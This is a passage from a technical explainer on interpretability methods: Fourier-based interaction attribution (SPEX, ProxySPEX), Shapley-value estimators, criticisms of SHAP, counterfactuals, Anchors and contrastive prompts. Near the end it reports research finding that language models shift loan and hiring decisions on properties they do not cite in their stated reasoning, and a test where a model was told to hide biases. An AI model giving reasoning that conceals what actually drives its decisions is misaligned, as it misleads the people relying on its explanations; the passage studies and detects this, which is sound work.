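| none and DP | 48 | 48 |
| I and IDP | −23 | −23 |
| D and P | −13 | −7 |
| ID and IP | 8 | 2 |

The second sum stays at −23, so its one large coefficient belongs to a set without postcode, which must be income alone. The third sum changes in size, from −13 to −7, so it must contain more than one large coefficient. In this small case, the two results are enough to separate them. Their average, −10, is the coefficient for debt record, and the remaining −3 of the original −13 is the coefficient for postcode.

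SPEX does this on a larger scale. It groups the features at random in three ways, each of which produces 256 sums. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, the sum's signs over many flips show which features are in that coefficient's set. SPEX chooses the flips from an error-correcting code, so it can still identify the set when some signs are wrong. It then subtracts the coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which often leaves another sum with only one large coefficient.

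The number of queries for n features is roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n, where the factor of 5 determines how many errors the code can correct. This gives about 25,000 queries for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000. The total grows slowly with prompt length but is large even for short prompts.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured faithfulness as R-squared on 10,000 random masks per input. SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful on long inputs than methods that score features separately, and it was competitive on short inputs with methods that check every interaction up to a fixed size.

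They also compared SPEX's results with human annotations in HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. In one case with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotations are a flat list and don't record how the items combine. The annotations can confirm that SPEX found relevant text, but not that the model used the sentences together.

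GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time on a changed version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma. In this version the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, checked both explanations by substituting synonyms. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" changed the failure rate little, but replacing all four words reduced it to almost zero. This is good evidence that SHAP's explanation was incomplete. To show that the combination mattered, they would also need to test replacing only "pulling" and "lever".

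### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by using a second pattern, which is that large interactions are usually hierarchical. If three words matter together, pairs of them and the single words tend to matter as well. The loan scorer fits this pattern because the features in its two interacting pairs also have effects of their own. In 20 samples each from film reviews and image captions, Butler and colleagues took the feature sets with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had large coefficients.

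Boosted trees learn such patterns well, because a tree first splits on one feature and then adds others beneath it. ProxySPEX therefore uses them as its surrogate:

1. It queries the language model on random masks.
2. It trains boosted trees to predict the output score from the mask.
3. It calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests on reviews and captions.
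4. It refits those coefficients to the original queries if this improves the predictions.

Calculating a tree's coefficients takes only sums and differences. Suppose a tree for the loan scorer splits first on income. The average score is 25 without income and 71 with it. The constant is half the sum, 48, and the coefficient for income is half the difference, (25 − 71)/2 = −23.

Suppose the tree then splits each income branch on debt record. In the branch without income, the averages are 20 and 30, so debt record has a coefficient of −5. In the branch with income, they are 56 and 86, so the coefficient is −15. Half the sum of these two coefficients is −10, which is the coefficient for debt record alone. Half their difference, (−5 + 15)/2, is 5, which is the coefficient for the interaction between income and debt record.

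Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Features per input | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Rate film reviews | 256–512 words | 20 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions from several articles | 64–128 sentences | 50 |
| DROP | Answer questions that involve counting or arithmetic | 256–512 words | 50 |
| MS-COCO | Match images with captions | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 |

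ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to explain the reviews and captions equally faithfully. It was only about three times faster for reviews and five times faster for captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. Its explanations were on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than those from LASSO, which scores features separately. The gap widened with more queries because LASSO stopped improving once it had learned the separate effects.

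ProxySPEX still needs many more queries than ContextCite. Butler and colleagues used between two and eight times n log₂ n queries, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. They also measured faithfulness on random masks that remove about half of the input. As the loan example shows, a surrogate can be accurate on such masks but less accurate on the full prompt.

The method can fail when interactions aren't hierarchical. Butler and colleagues simulated a function made up of ten interactions among five features each, with no effects from smaller subsets of those features, and boosted trees learned it poorly. Trees are built one split at a time. If a feature matters only in combination with four others, splitting on it alone improves nothing, so the training algorithm has no basis for choosing that split. SPEX doesn't depend on hierarchy, but it can fail if the function has too many large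 coefficients.

ProxySPEX reports the interactions in its fitted trees, which may differ from those in the language model even when the trees fit well. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and introduces ProxySHAP to correct for the difference. ProxySHAP also fits trees, but then estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them to the result. It also computes interactions from the trees faster than ProxySPEX does. ProxySPEX's calculation can grow exponentially with tree depth, so ProxySPEX has to discard some coefficients.

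ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, often by a wide margin. The correction is useful mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For longer inputs or larger interactions, the estimate of the errors becomes so noisy that the correction can make the result worse, so Thies and colleagues recommend leaving it out unless there are very many queries. In many of their tabular tests, the model being explained was made of boosted trees, which favours a surrogate of the same kind. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on language and image models, where this doesn't apply.

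### Treating parts of a model as features

The same procedure works on anything that software can switch off. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between tokens. This requires white-box access, because the software sets the output of selected heads to zero inside the model. As the output score, they used the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history.

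They studied three groups of layers, at the start, middle and end of the model, with 96 heads in each group. They measured accuracy for 5,000 random subsets of each group's heads, which took about two and a half hours per group. They then used the fitted surrogate to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions.

The heads selected with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those selected with LASSO or the best of 5,000 random subsets at every pruning level tested. In some cases, the pruned model was more accurate than the full one. The test is so small that one question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, so minor differences could be due to chance, but the advantage was consistent across the three groups.

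The coefficients also showed that heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently. Interactions grew stronger in later layers, mainly among heads in the same layer. The coefficients identify which heads depend on one another for these questions, but not what any of them computes.

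## Shapley values and how they are estimated

LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel width the user chooses. Shapley values need no such setting, because four conditions determine them completely once the user chooses a value function. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team members and the output score as the winnings.

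For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features without i. The last bracket is what feature i adds to S. The weight is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average effect of adding feature i when the software adds the features one at a time in a random order.

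The loan scorer's three features have six orders:

| Order | Income | Debt record | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, P | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| I, P, D | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| D, I, P | 50 | 10 | 12 |
| D, P, I | 62 | 10 | 0 |
| P, I, D | 42 | 30 | 0 |
| P, D, I | 62 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 46 | 20 | 6 |

Every row sums to 92 − 20 = 72, so the averages also sum to 72. Features that interact share the extra points equally, so the 20 points from the interaction between income and debt record are split 10 to each.

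These values equal the coefficients of the equal-weight linear fit in the previous section, but only because no interaction in the loan scorer involves more than two features. Suppose the full application scored 98 instead of 92 and the other seven scores stayed the same. This would add a 6-point interaction among all three features. The Shapley values would each rise by 2, to 48, 22 and 8, which sum to the required 78. The linear coefficients would each rise by only 1.5, so their sum would be 1.5 points too low.

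### The four axioms

- Efficiency: the values sum to the difference between the full score and the score with every feature removed.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two. A bank that averages two scorers can therefore average their attributions.

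No other rule satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a slightly different list, which includes consistency, meaning that a feature's value can't fall if its contribution to every set stays the same or rises. They claimed that consistency makes symmetry unnecessary. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) disproves this with a counterexample and gives full proofs of the theorems behind SHAP. A rule that always adds income first, debt record second and postcode third gives them values of 30, 30 and 12. This rule is efficient and consistent, but it violates symmetry because a feature's value depends on when it is added.

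### Estimating the values from a sample

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^d sets. That is eight for the loan scorer, about a million for 20 features and roughly 10³⁰ for a 100-word prompt. Each calculation of v(S), called an evaluation below, takes many queries if the software averages over background rows.

Permutation sampling, the most direct shortcut, draws random orders of the features, adds the features one at a time in each order, and averages what each one adds. Each order takes d + 1 evaluations for d features. In the loan example, the standard deviation of income's contribution across orders is about 13 points, so the average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about 1.3 points. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. The method is also wasteful, because each evaluation helps to estimate at most two features' values.

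KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, uses every evaluation for every feature. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the scores of randomly masked inputs. Unlike LIME, it forces the fit to be exact for the full input and for the empty one, and it gives each set S in between the weight

w(S) = 1 / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, a regression on all the sets returns the Shapley values exactly, as Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988. Very small and very large sets count most. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five.

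For three features, all six sets between the empty set and the full set have the same weight, and the regression gives 46, 20 and 6. The constrained fit gives the applicant a score of exactly 92, compared with 84 without the constraint, but its error is larger elsewhere. For an application with only the income, it predicts 66, while the real score is 50.

In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the sets, so its estimates depend on which sets it draws. The original version draws sets in proportion to their weights. With 100 features, it draws one-feature sets about 25 times as often as 50-feature sets. Leverage-score sampling, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, instead draws sets according to how much each one could influence the fit. For KernelSHAP, this means choosing a size uniformly at random, then a random set of that size. With a sample somewhat larger than the number of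 features, this method guarantees a fit almost as good as one to all 2^d sets.

### Pairs and polynomials

Paired sampling improves KernelSHAP more than any other change to its sampling. Whenever the software evaluates a set of features, it also evaluates the complement, the set of all the other features. Developers adopted this because it worked, although for years nobody could fully explain why.

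*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) improves KernelSHAP by adding terms for interactions to its regression, then dividing each interaction equally among its features. For the loan scorer, the debt record's own term is 10 and its interaction with income is 20, so its Shapley value is 10 + 20/2 = 20. The estimates converge to the exact values whichever interactions the user includes. However, the regression needs more model evaluations than it has terms, and a hundred features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

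Without paired sampling, adding terms for pairs of features made the estimates more accurate, and adding terms for triples improved them further. Adding the pair terms made no difference when paired sampling was used. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling already gives exactly the estimates that PolySHAP gives with a term for every pair.

### Why only the odd part counts

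Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, supply the general reason. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

odd(S) = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2

even(S) = [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2

The even part is the same for a set and its complement, and it has no effect on Shapley values. Each order of the features can be paired with its reverse. If adding income changes the even part from one value to another in the first order, adding it in the reverse order changes the even part from the second value back to the first. The two changes cancel in the average, so Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

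| Features kept | none | I | D | P | ID | IP | DP | IDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd part | −36 | 10 | −16 | −30 | 30 | 16 | −10 | 36 |
| Even part | 56 | 40 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 40 | 56 |

In the odd part of the loan scorer, income adds 46 points to every set, debt record adds 20 and postcode adds 6. The interactions have disappeared, because interactions between two features belong to the even part of the Fourier form. Adding the features in a single order is now enough to find all three Shapley values.

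Earlier papers had already noted that Shapley values depend only on the Fourier coefficients for odd numbers of features. The new theorem shows that when sampling pairs every set with its complement, KernelSHAP's regression splits into separate problems for the odd and even parts, so errors in fitting the even part no longer distort the Shapley values. The theorem also explains the PolySHAP result, since terms for pairs of features improve only the fit to the even part. Adding terms for triples does help, but then adding terms for groups of four changes nothing.

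A drawback of pairing is that it halves the number of independent sets the software samples. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) analyses pairing in simpler estimators, which average weighted scores instead of fitting a regression. Pairing lowers their expected error if the product of v(S) and v(complement of S) is positive on average. This is always true of probabilities, but logits can be negative, and pairing can then increase the error. In the regression tests by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, paired sampling did better than unpaired sampling on every dataset.

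### OddSHAP

The same paper introduces OddSHAP, which spends its whole budget on the odd part:

1. It evaluates random sets in pairs.
2. It fits boosted trees to the scores and uses ProxySPEX to pick the largest interactions among odd numbers of features.
3. It fits a regression with only those interactions and the single features, using half the difference between the two scores in each pair.
4. It divides each interaction equally among its features.

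OddSHAP uses about one regression term for every ten evaluations. If the budget is too small to give each feature its own term, it returns the trees' own Shapley values.

The researchers tested it on 30 predictions from each of eight models, all with known Shapley values. The table shows the mean squared error for four of the models at about 100 evaluations per feature. The average rank is among 11 estimators across all eight models, and 1 is best. RegressionMSR fits boosted trees and then corrects for their errors.

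| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 features (millionths) | Cancer, 30 features (millionths) | Health survey, 79 features (millionths) | Crime, 101 features | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 620 | 110 | 3,500 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| KernelSHAP with leverage scores | 77 | 32 | 620 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 31 | 300 | 240 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 46 | 4.2 | 58 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

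OddSHAP's lead comes from the tabular models. These were all boosted trees, which favours OddSHAP because it uses boosted trees to find interactions. RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on both neural networks, the film-review model and an image classifier. OddSHAP's gains on these networks are also small in practical terms. On film reviews, the typical error (the square root of the reported squared error) falls from about 0.009 with KernelSHAP to 0.007 with OddSHAP.

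For the tabular models, each evaluation averaged the model's output over 50 background rows. At 100 evaluations per feature, that makes 5,000 queries per feature, which is practical for boosted trees but not for a large language model.

The accuracy of FFD-RD, a competitor to OddSHAP, depends heavily on the type of model. FFD-RD evaluates a fixed list of sets and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. It beat OddSHAP on the cancer model, with an error of 0.64 millionths, but on film reviews its error was 1,600 millionths, about 35 times OddSHAP's. Interactions among that many features seem to be negligible in tree models but common in neural networks.

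### Choosing the sets as the results come in

All these estimators choose their sets without using the scores. *ShaplEIG* (2026) introduced an adaptive method. It fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts v(S) for every set along with its uncertainty, and evaluates the set that is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. The method is accurate, but a run of 2,048 evaluations could take 23 hours.

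*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) applies the result about odd functions to this method. It selects sets in pairs, models only the odd part and refits its settings only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. On a model with 101 features, the calculations other than the evaluations took less than a minute instead of 18 hours, with similar accuracy.

The researchers compared seven estimators on 15 models with 13 to 111 features, including image and language models. ShapleyOG had an average rank of 1.3 to 1.5, depending on the budget, and OddSHAP had 2.0 to 2.6. ShapleyOG came first in every test with 64 or more features. It did worse on some small models, including one with 13 features where its average rank was above 3, and the researchers don't know why.

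Whether ShapleyOG saves time depends on how long each model evaluation takes. If an evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner, because ShapleyOG takes longer to choose sets. If it takes a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time, which makes it the better choice for most language models. Fumagalli and Witter co-authored the papers on PolySHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

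### TreeSHAP reads the model

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, is often much faster than any of these methods, but it isn't model-agnostic. It works only on decision trees and sums of trees, and it needs access to their splits. Each leaf of a tree depends only on the features along the path to it, so TreeSHAP can calculate the leaf's contribution directly. Because Shapley values are linear, it can then add these contributions across leaves and trees. The result is exact, and researchers use it to check the estimators above.

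The original version of TreeSHAP also uses the tree to fill in removed features. If a tree splits on income and 70% of the training rows went left, TreeSHAP handles a missing income by averaging the outputs of the two branches with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) classifies this as an approximation to conditional replacement, whereas KernelSHAP in practice uses marginal replacement. The two algorithms can therefore give different Shapley values for the same prediction, even without estimation error.

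### Do the axioms fit the question?

More evaluations bring an estimate closer to the exact Shapley value, but even the exact value may not answer the user's question. *The Explanation Game* (2025) separates these two problems by using different names for exact SHAP scores and the SHAP software's output. In the loan example, income's value of 46 is exact, but income's effect is not 46 in any of the six orders. Removing income from the full application lowers the score by 62.

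Kumar and colleagues argue that the axioms don't match what people want from an explanation. Applicants often want to know how to get a better result. Suppose a score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among applicants. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, but they might think raising it would help, because x is above average and its Shapley value is positive.

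Kumar and colleagues also question linearity, which game theorists regard as the least obvious of the axioms. Without it, other rules are possible, such as one that gives nothing to dummy features and divides the total equally among the rest. Each feature of the loan application would then get 24. Kumar and colleagues accept that linearity gives sensible results for models that add up their inputs, but for a model that multiplies them, it can produce the same equal split. If three independent features with a mean of zero have the values 1, 2 and 10, their product is 20 and each gets 6.67. This is reasonable in one sense, because replacing any of the three with its average makes the product zero, but it doesn't show the user that one of the inputs is unusually large.

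The choice of features can also change the Shapley values. Suppose a scorer uses only income and debt record, with the same scores as before (20, 50, 30 and 80). The Shapley values are 40 for income and 20 for debt record. An auditor then adds an exact copy of the debt record as a third feature and uses conditional replacement, so that either copy reveals the other. Income rises to 43.3, and the two copies get 8.3 each, or 16.7 together. The predictions are the same, but debt looks less important. Frye and colleagues suggest counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. A copy that comes after the original then gets zero, but the user has to know which features cause which.

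### Credit for irrelevant features

A group around the computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva makes a more radical objection. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally common:

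| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The input to explain is x1 = x2 = 1. While x1 is 1, changing x2 doesn't affect the output, which stays at 1. The average output is 0.75 when both features vary, 1 when the software keeps only x1, and 1.25 when it keeps only x2. Adding x1 raises the average by 0.25 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added second. These effects cancel, so x1 gets a Shapley value of 0 and x2 gets all the credit, 0.25. Marginal and conditional replacement give the same result here because the features are independent, so neither avoids the problem. The group has also built continuous models with the same problem.

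The usual reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) provides terms for this difference, distinguishing, among other cases, a feature that a function never depends on from one that has no effect near a particular input. In the example, x2 affects the output when x1 is 0, so it isn't a dummy and the axioms don't require its Shapley value to be zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the reply because the feature that decides a prediction can get a score of zero while one that can't change it gets the largest score. The arithmetic is not in dispute, but most users would wrongly take x1's score of zero to mean that x1 didn't matter for this input.

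Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, attribute the problem to the value function and propose replacements for it, while keeping Shapley's formula. In one version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S at their current values guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise. In the example, v is 1 for every set that contains x1, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. For numerical outputs, the user has to decide how large a change counts as a different output.

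Their program, nuSHAP, estimates these scores. For complex models it can't prove that an output is guaranteed, so it checks only a sample of inputs. In the 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top features. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better, because the tools measure different things. nuSHAP's scores show which features are enough to secure an output, but not how many points each one contributed.

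The value function also determines whether features that the model ignores can get credit. Marginal replacement guarantees that these features get a Shapley value of zero, but conditional replacement doesn't, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defends conditional replacement, arguing that this guarantee rarely matters because trained models tend to use every available feature at least slightly.

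In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the choice of axioms as a modelling decision. They think the choice of value function often matters most, and recommend that researchers report the value function with every result. This is a reasonable answer to much of the criticism, but it means that the axioms alone can't justify a particular set of scores.

Shapley values are poorly suited to choosing which features to keep, at least under the usual value functions. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and only x3 directly affects the outcome. Each step adds random noise with a variance of 1. If v(S) is the variance that the features in S explain, the Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, even though x1 and x2 add nothing once x3 is known. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance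 Measures* (2025) describes a related criticism by Verdinelli and Wasserman, that with a value function based on predictive power, a feature is guaranteed a Shapley value of zero only if it is independent of both the outcome and all the other features. A developer who wants to drop x1 and x2 should retrain the model without them and compare the errors.

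## Searching for the change that alters the answer

Some tools return a changed input that gets a different answer, or a rule under which the answer stays the same. An attribution doesn't show people how to get a different result. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a feature had a positive Shapley value although any change to it would have lowered the score.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a changed input that produces a different output of a chosen kind. To find one, software solves

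minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = target, with x′ in A

where x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, d is the size of the change and A is the set of inputs the user allows. For a numerical score, the condition becomes f(x′) ≥ threshold.

Suppose a lender's model subtracts twice the debt from the income, both in thousands of dollars, and approves scores of 30 or more. An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $10,000 scores 20, so the lender refuses the loan. Either of these changes would reverse the decision:

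| Change | New score | Size in dollars | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $10,000 more | 50 − 20 = 30 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Pay off $5,000 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 5,000 | 1 |

The last column assumes standard deviations among applicants of $20,000 for income and $5,000 for debt. Paying off debt is the smaller change in dollars, but earning more is the smaller change in standard deviations. If d is the straight-line distance in dollars, the best answer is to earn $2,000 more and pay off $4,000 of debt. All three answers are valid. An applicant who receives only one may never learn of an easier option, so it helps if a tool returns several.

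The set A keeps the answers usable. It can exclude negative debts, hold a person's age fixed, or let years of education rise but not fall. It can also exclude combinations of values that rarely occur in the data, where the model's outputs are extrapolations. Without a plausibility constraint, the search may exploit a quirk of the model. Luss and colleagues point out that adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a model, solve a version of the same problem without requiring a realistic result.

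An auditor looking for discrimination needs the opposite constraint. The search may change only features the applicant can't change, such as sex or ethnicity. If changing these alone reverses the decision, the model depends on at least one of them.

### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for a rule that keeps the prediction the same when other features change. For a classifier that rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". LIME gives "not" a positive weight in this sentence, so a reader might wrongly expect the word to have the same effect elsewhere. The anchor applies only to texts that contain both words.

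The precision of a rule R is the share of changed inputs z satisfying the rule that keep the original prediction:

prec(R) = P(f(z) = f(x) given that z satisfies R)

An anchor needs a precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Software can only estimate precision from samples, so the formal requirement is P(prec(R) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of error. If several rules qualify, the best is the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of changed inputs that satisfy the rule.

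The software builds the rule one condition at a time:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. It creates candidates by adding one condition to the current rule.
3. It queries the model on changed inputs that satisfy the candidates. Most queries go to the candidate with the highest estimated precision and its closest rival, until one is clearly ahead.
4. It stops if the winner's precision is reliably above τ, and otherwise adds another condition.

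Even if every changed input keeps the prediction, the last check alone takes 59 queries to rule out a precision below 95% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to boosted trees that predict whether LendingClub loans will go bad. A FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict "bad loan". For one applicant, the rule for "good loan" required a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Another anchor revealed a flaw in a model that answers questions about pictures. For a photograph of a dog, the word "What" was enough to produce the answer "dog", even when the question was "What floor is featured in this picture?"

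The 95% is measured on the changed inputs that the software generates, which may differ from the inputs the model receives in use. A rule with 95% precision can also fail for every member of a group that makes up 5% of cases. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method must divide continuous features into ranges, which creates arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no rule if the precision requirement is too strict.

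### Contrastive prompts

A chatbot's answer has no class label to flip, so CELL, a method by Luss and colleagues, looks for a change to the prompt that makes a score, such as the contradiction score, cross a threshold. It measures the size of the change by counting the pieces of the prompt that a second model has rewritten. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposite answer to a question about political trends when the prompt asked about "conservatism" instead of "right-wing conservatism".

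The simpler of the paper's two algorithms, m-CELL, rewrites each word in turn and queries the model on every version. If none passes the threshold, it keeps the best version and repeats this on the remaining words. This can take up to 210 queries (20 + 19 + … + 1) for a 20-word prompt and 45,150 for a 300-word prompt.

CELL works within a fixed budget of queries. It starts from a batch of changed prompts, some made from the original and some from earlier attempts. It then repeatedly halves the number of starting points and doubles the number of variations on each. With 8 starting points and 96 queries, for example, it tests 4 variations of each, then 8 variations of each of the best 4 results, then 16 of each of the best 2. If nothing passes, it keeps trying new batches until the budget runs out. In tests on news summaries, the number of queries levelled off as the documents grew longer.

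A failed search doesn't prove that no such prompt exists. When CELL replaced pairs of words instead of single words, its success rate at finding contradictions rose from 58% to 71%, so the single-word search had missed a working change for at least 13% of the prompts. Replacing pairs also made the edits less precise, increasing their average size from 19% to 26% of the prompt's length.

Luss and colleagues also prompted Llama to write a minimal edit that would produce a contradictory answer. Its edits succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL's. CELL had an advantage in this comparison because it could test many prompts and keep the best, while Llama had one attempt. Some of CELL's successes may also be luck, because a search over sampled answers will sometimes keep a prompt whose answer differed by chance. CELL's success rate was indeed higher at settings that made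 the answers more random. Running the final pair of prompts several times would reveal such cases.

### Language models that design the tests

CELL changes words without regard to their meaning. A language model can instead generate a hypothesis about which property of the input affects the output, then write inputs to test it.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an early trial of this approach, used more than 2,000 purpose-built functions whose behaviour was known. They included formulas, operations on strings of letters, and scores for how closely a word relates to a hidden topic. A language model chose inputs, saw the outputs and wrote a description of the function. When the topic was "road transport", GPT-4 noticed a high score for "car", tried other vehicles and settled on "ground transportation". This was slightly too broad, because "train" had scored only 0.13.

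GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds only to spiders. When the researchers supplied ten starting words, two of them related to the topic, its success on topic functions rose from 56% to 89%. It also missed small exceptions, such as the one continent excluded from a function that returns countries' capitals.

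Language models also tend to choose tests that can't prove their guesses wrong. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess, so they learned little from the result. Instructions designed to counter this habit raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%.

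### Finding biases with paired inputs

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) separate guessing which properties influence a model's decisions from testing those guesses. Their system looks for influential properties that the model doesn't give as reasons. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

1. A language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes properties that might influence a decision. It doesn't see any of the decisions.
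2. Another model writes two versions of each input that differ in one property.
3. A judge model rejects properties whose edits also change something else. It removed 42% of the candidates.
4. The model under test writes its reasoning and decides on both versions.
5. The system tests whether decisions shift in one direction. It also checks whether the reasoning cites the property in more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. If so, it drops the property.

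Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found 52 biases that the models did not mention, which shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Some of the 52 overlap, such as those found by changing a first name and by changing the pronouns.

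The largest effect on loan approvals was in Claude Sonnet 4, which approved minority applicants 6 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications, the applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. The model treated the income as a sign of possible fraud when the applicant was described as "Caucasian", and as a strength when the applicant was described as "African American". Less predictably, Gemma 3 27B approved applications in formal language 4.4 percentage points more often than casual ones with the same finances.

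To limit false positives, the system uses 30 inputs to propose properties and between 766 and 2,500 to test each one. It uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different decisions. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the model approves only the formal version in 65 and only the casual one in 35. The difference in approval rates is 3 points, and the test statistic is (65 − 35)² / (65 + 35) = 9, which gives a p-value of 0.003. That would be significant if only one property were tested, but the Bonferroni correction for 90 properties lowers the threshold to 0.05/90 = 0.0006. The same proportions in 2,000 pairs give a p-value of about 0.00002, which passes. The system also uses stricter thresholds at early stages so that repeated checks don't produce extra false positives.

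The researchers calculated the 95% confidence intervals for the 52 biases with a formula for independent samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. This would explain why a third of the intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the strict test.

To check that the system can find a known bias, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants. The system found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, with the right direction each time, and correctly dropped all 40 that the model was told to state openly. The instructions were to "always" approve or reject, so the result is weak evidence about whether the system can find effects of 3 points.

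If the system doesn't flag a property, that is only weak evidence that the property has no effect. When the researchers rewrote the hiring edits three times for Gemma 3 12B, willingness to relocate, which the system had not flagged, raised acceptance by 2.2 to 3.1 points. The gender edits that it had flagged raised acceptance by only 0.2 to 2.4 points. The system also can't find a bias that no model proposes.

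*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to compare two models instead of two inputs. A language model describes a difference after seeing about 20 pairs of answers, and a statistical test checks the description on answers that the language model has not seen. The correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, which is looser than Bonferroni's limit on the chance of any false finding.

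### When any edit would do

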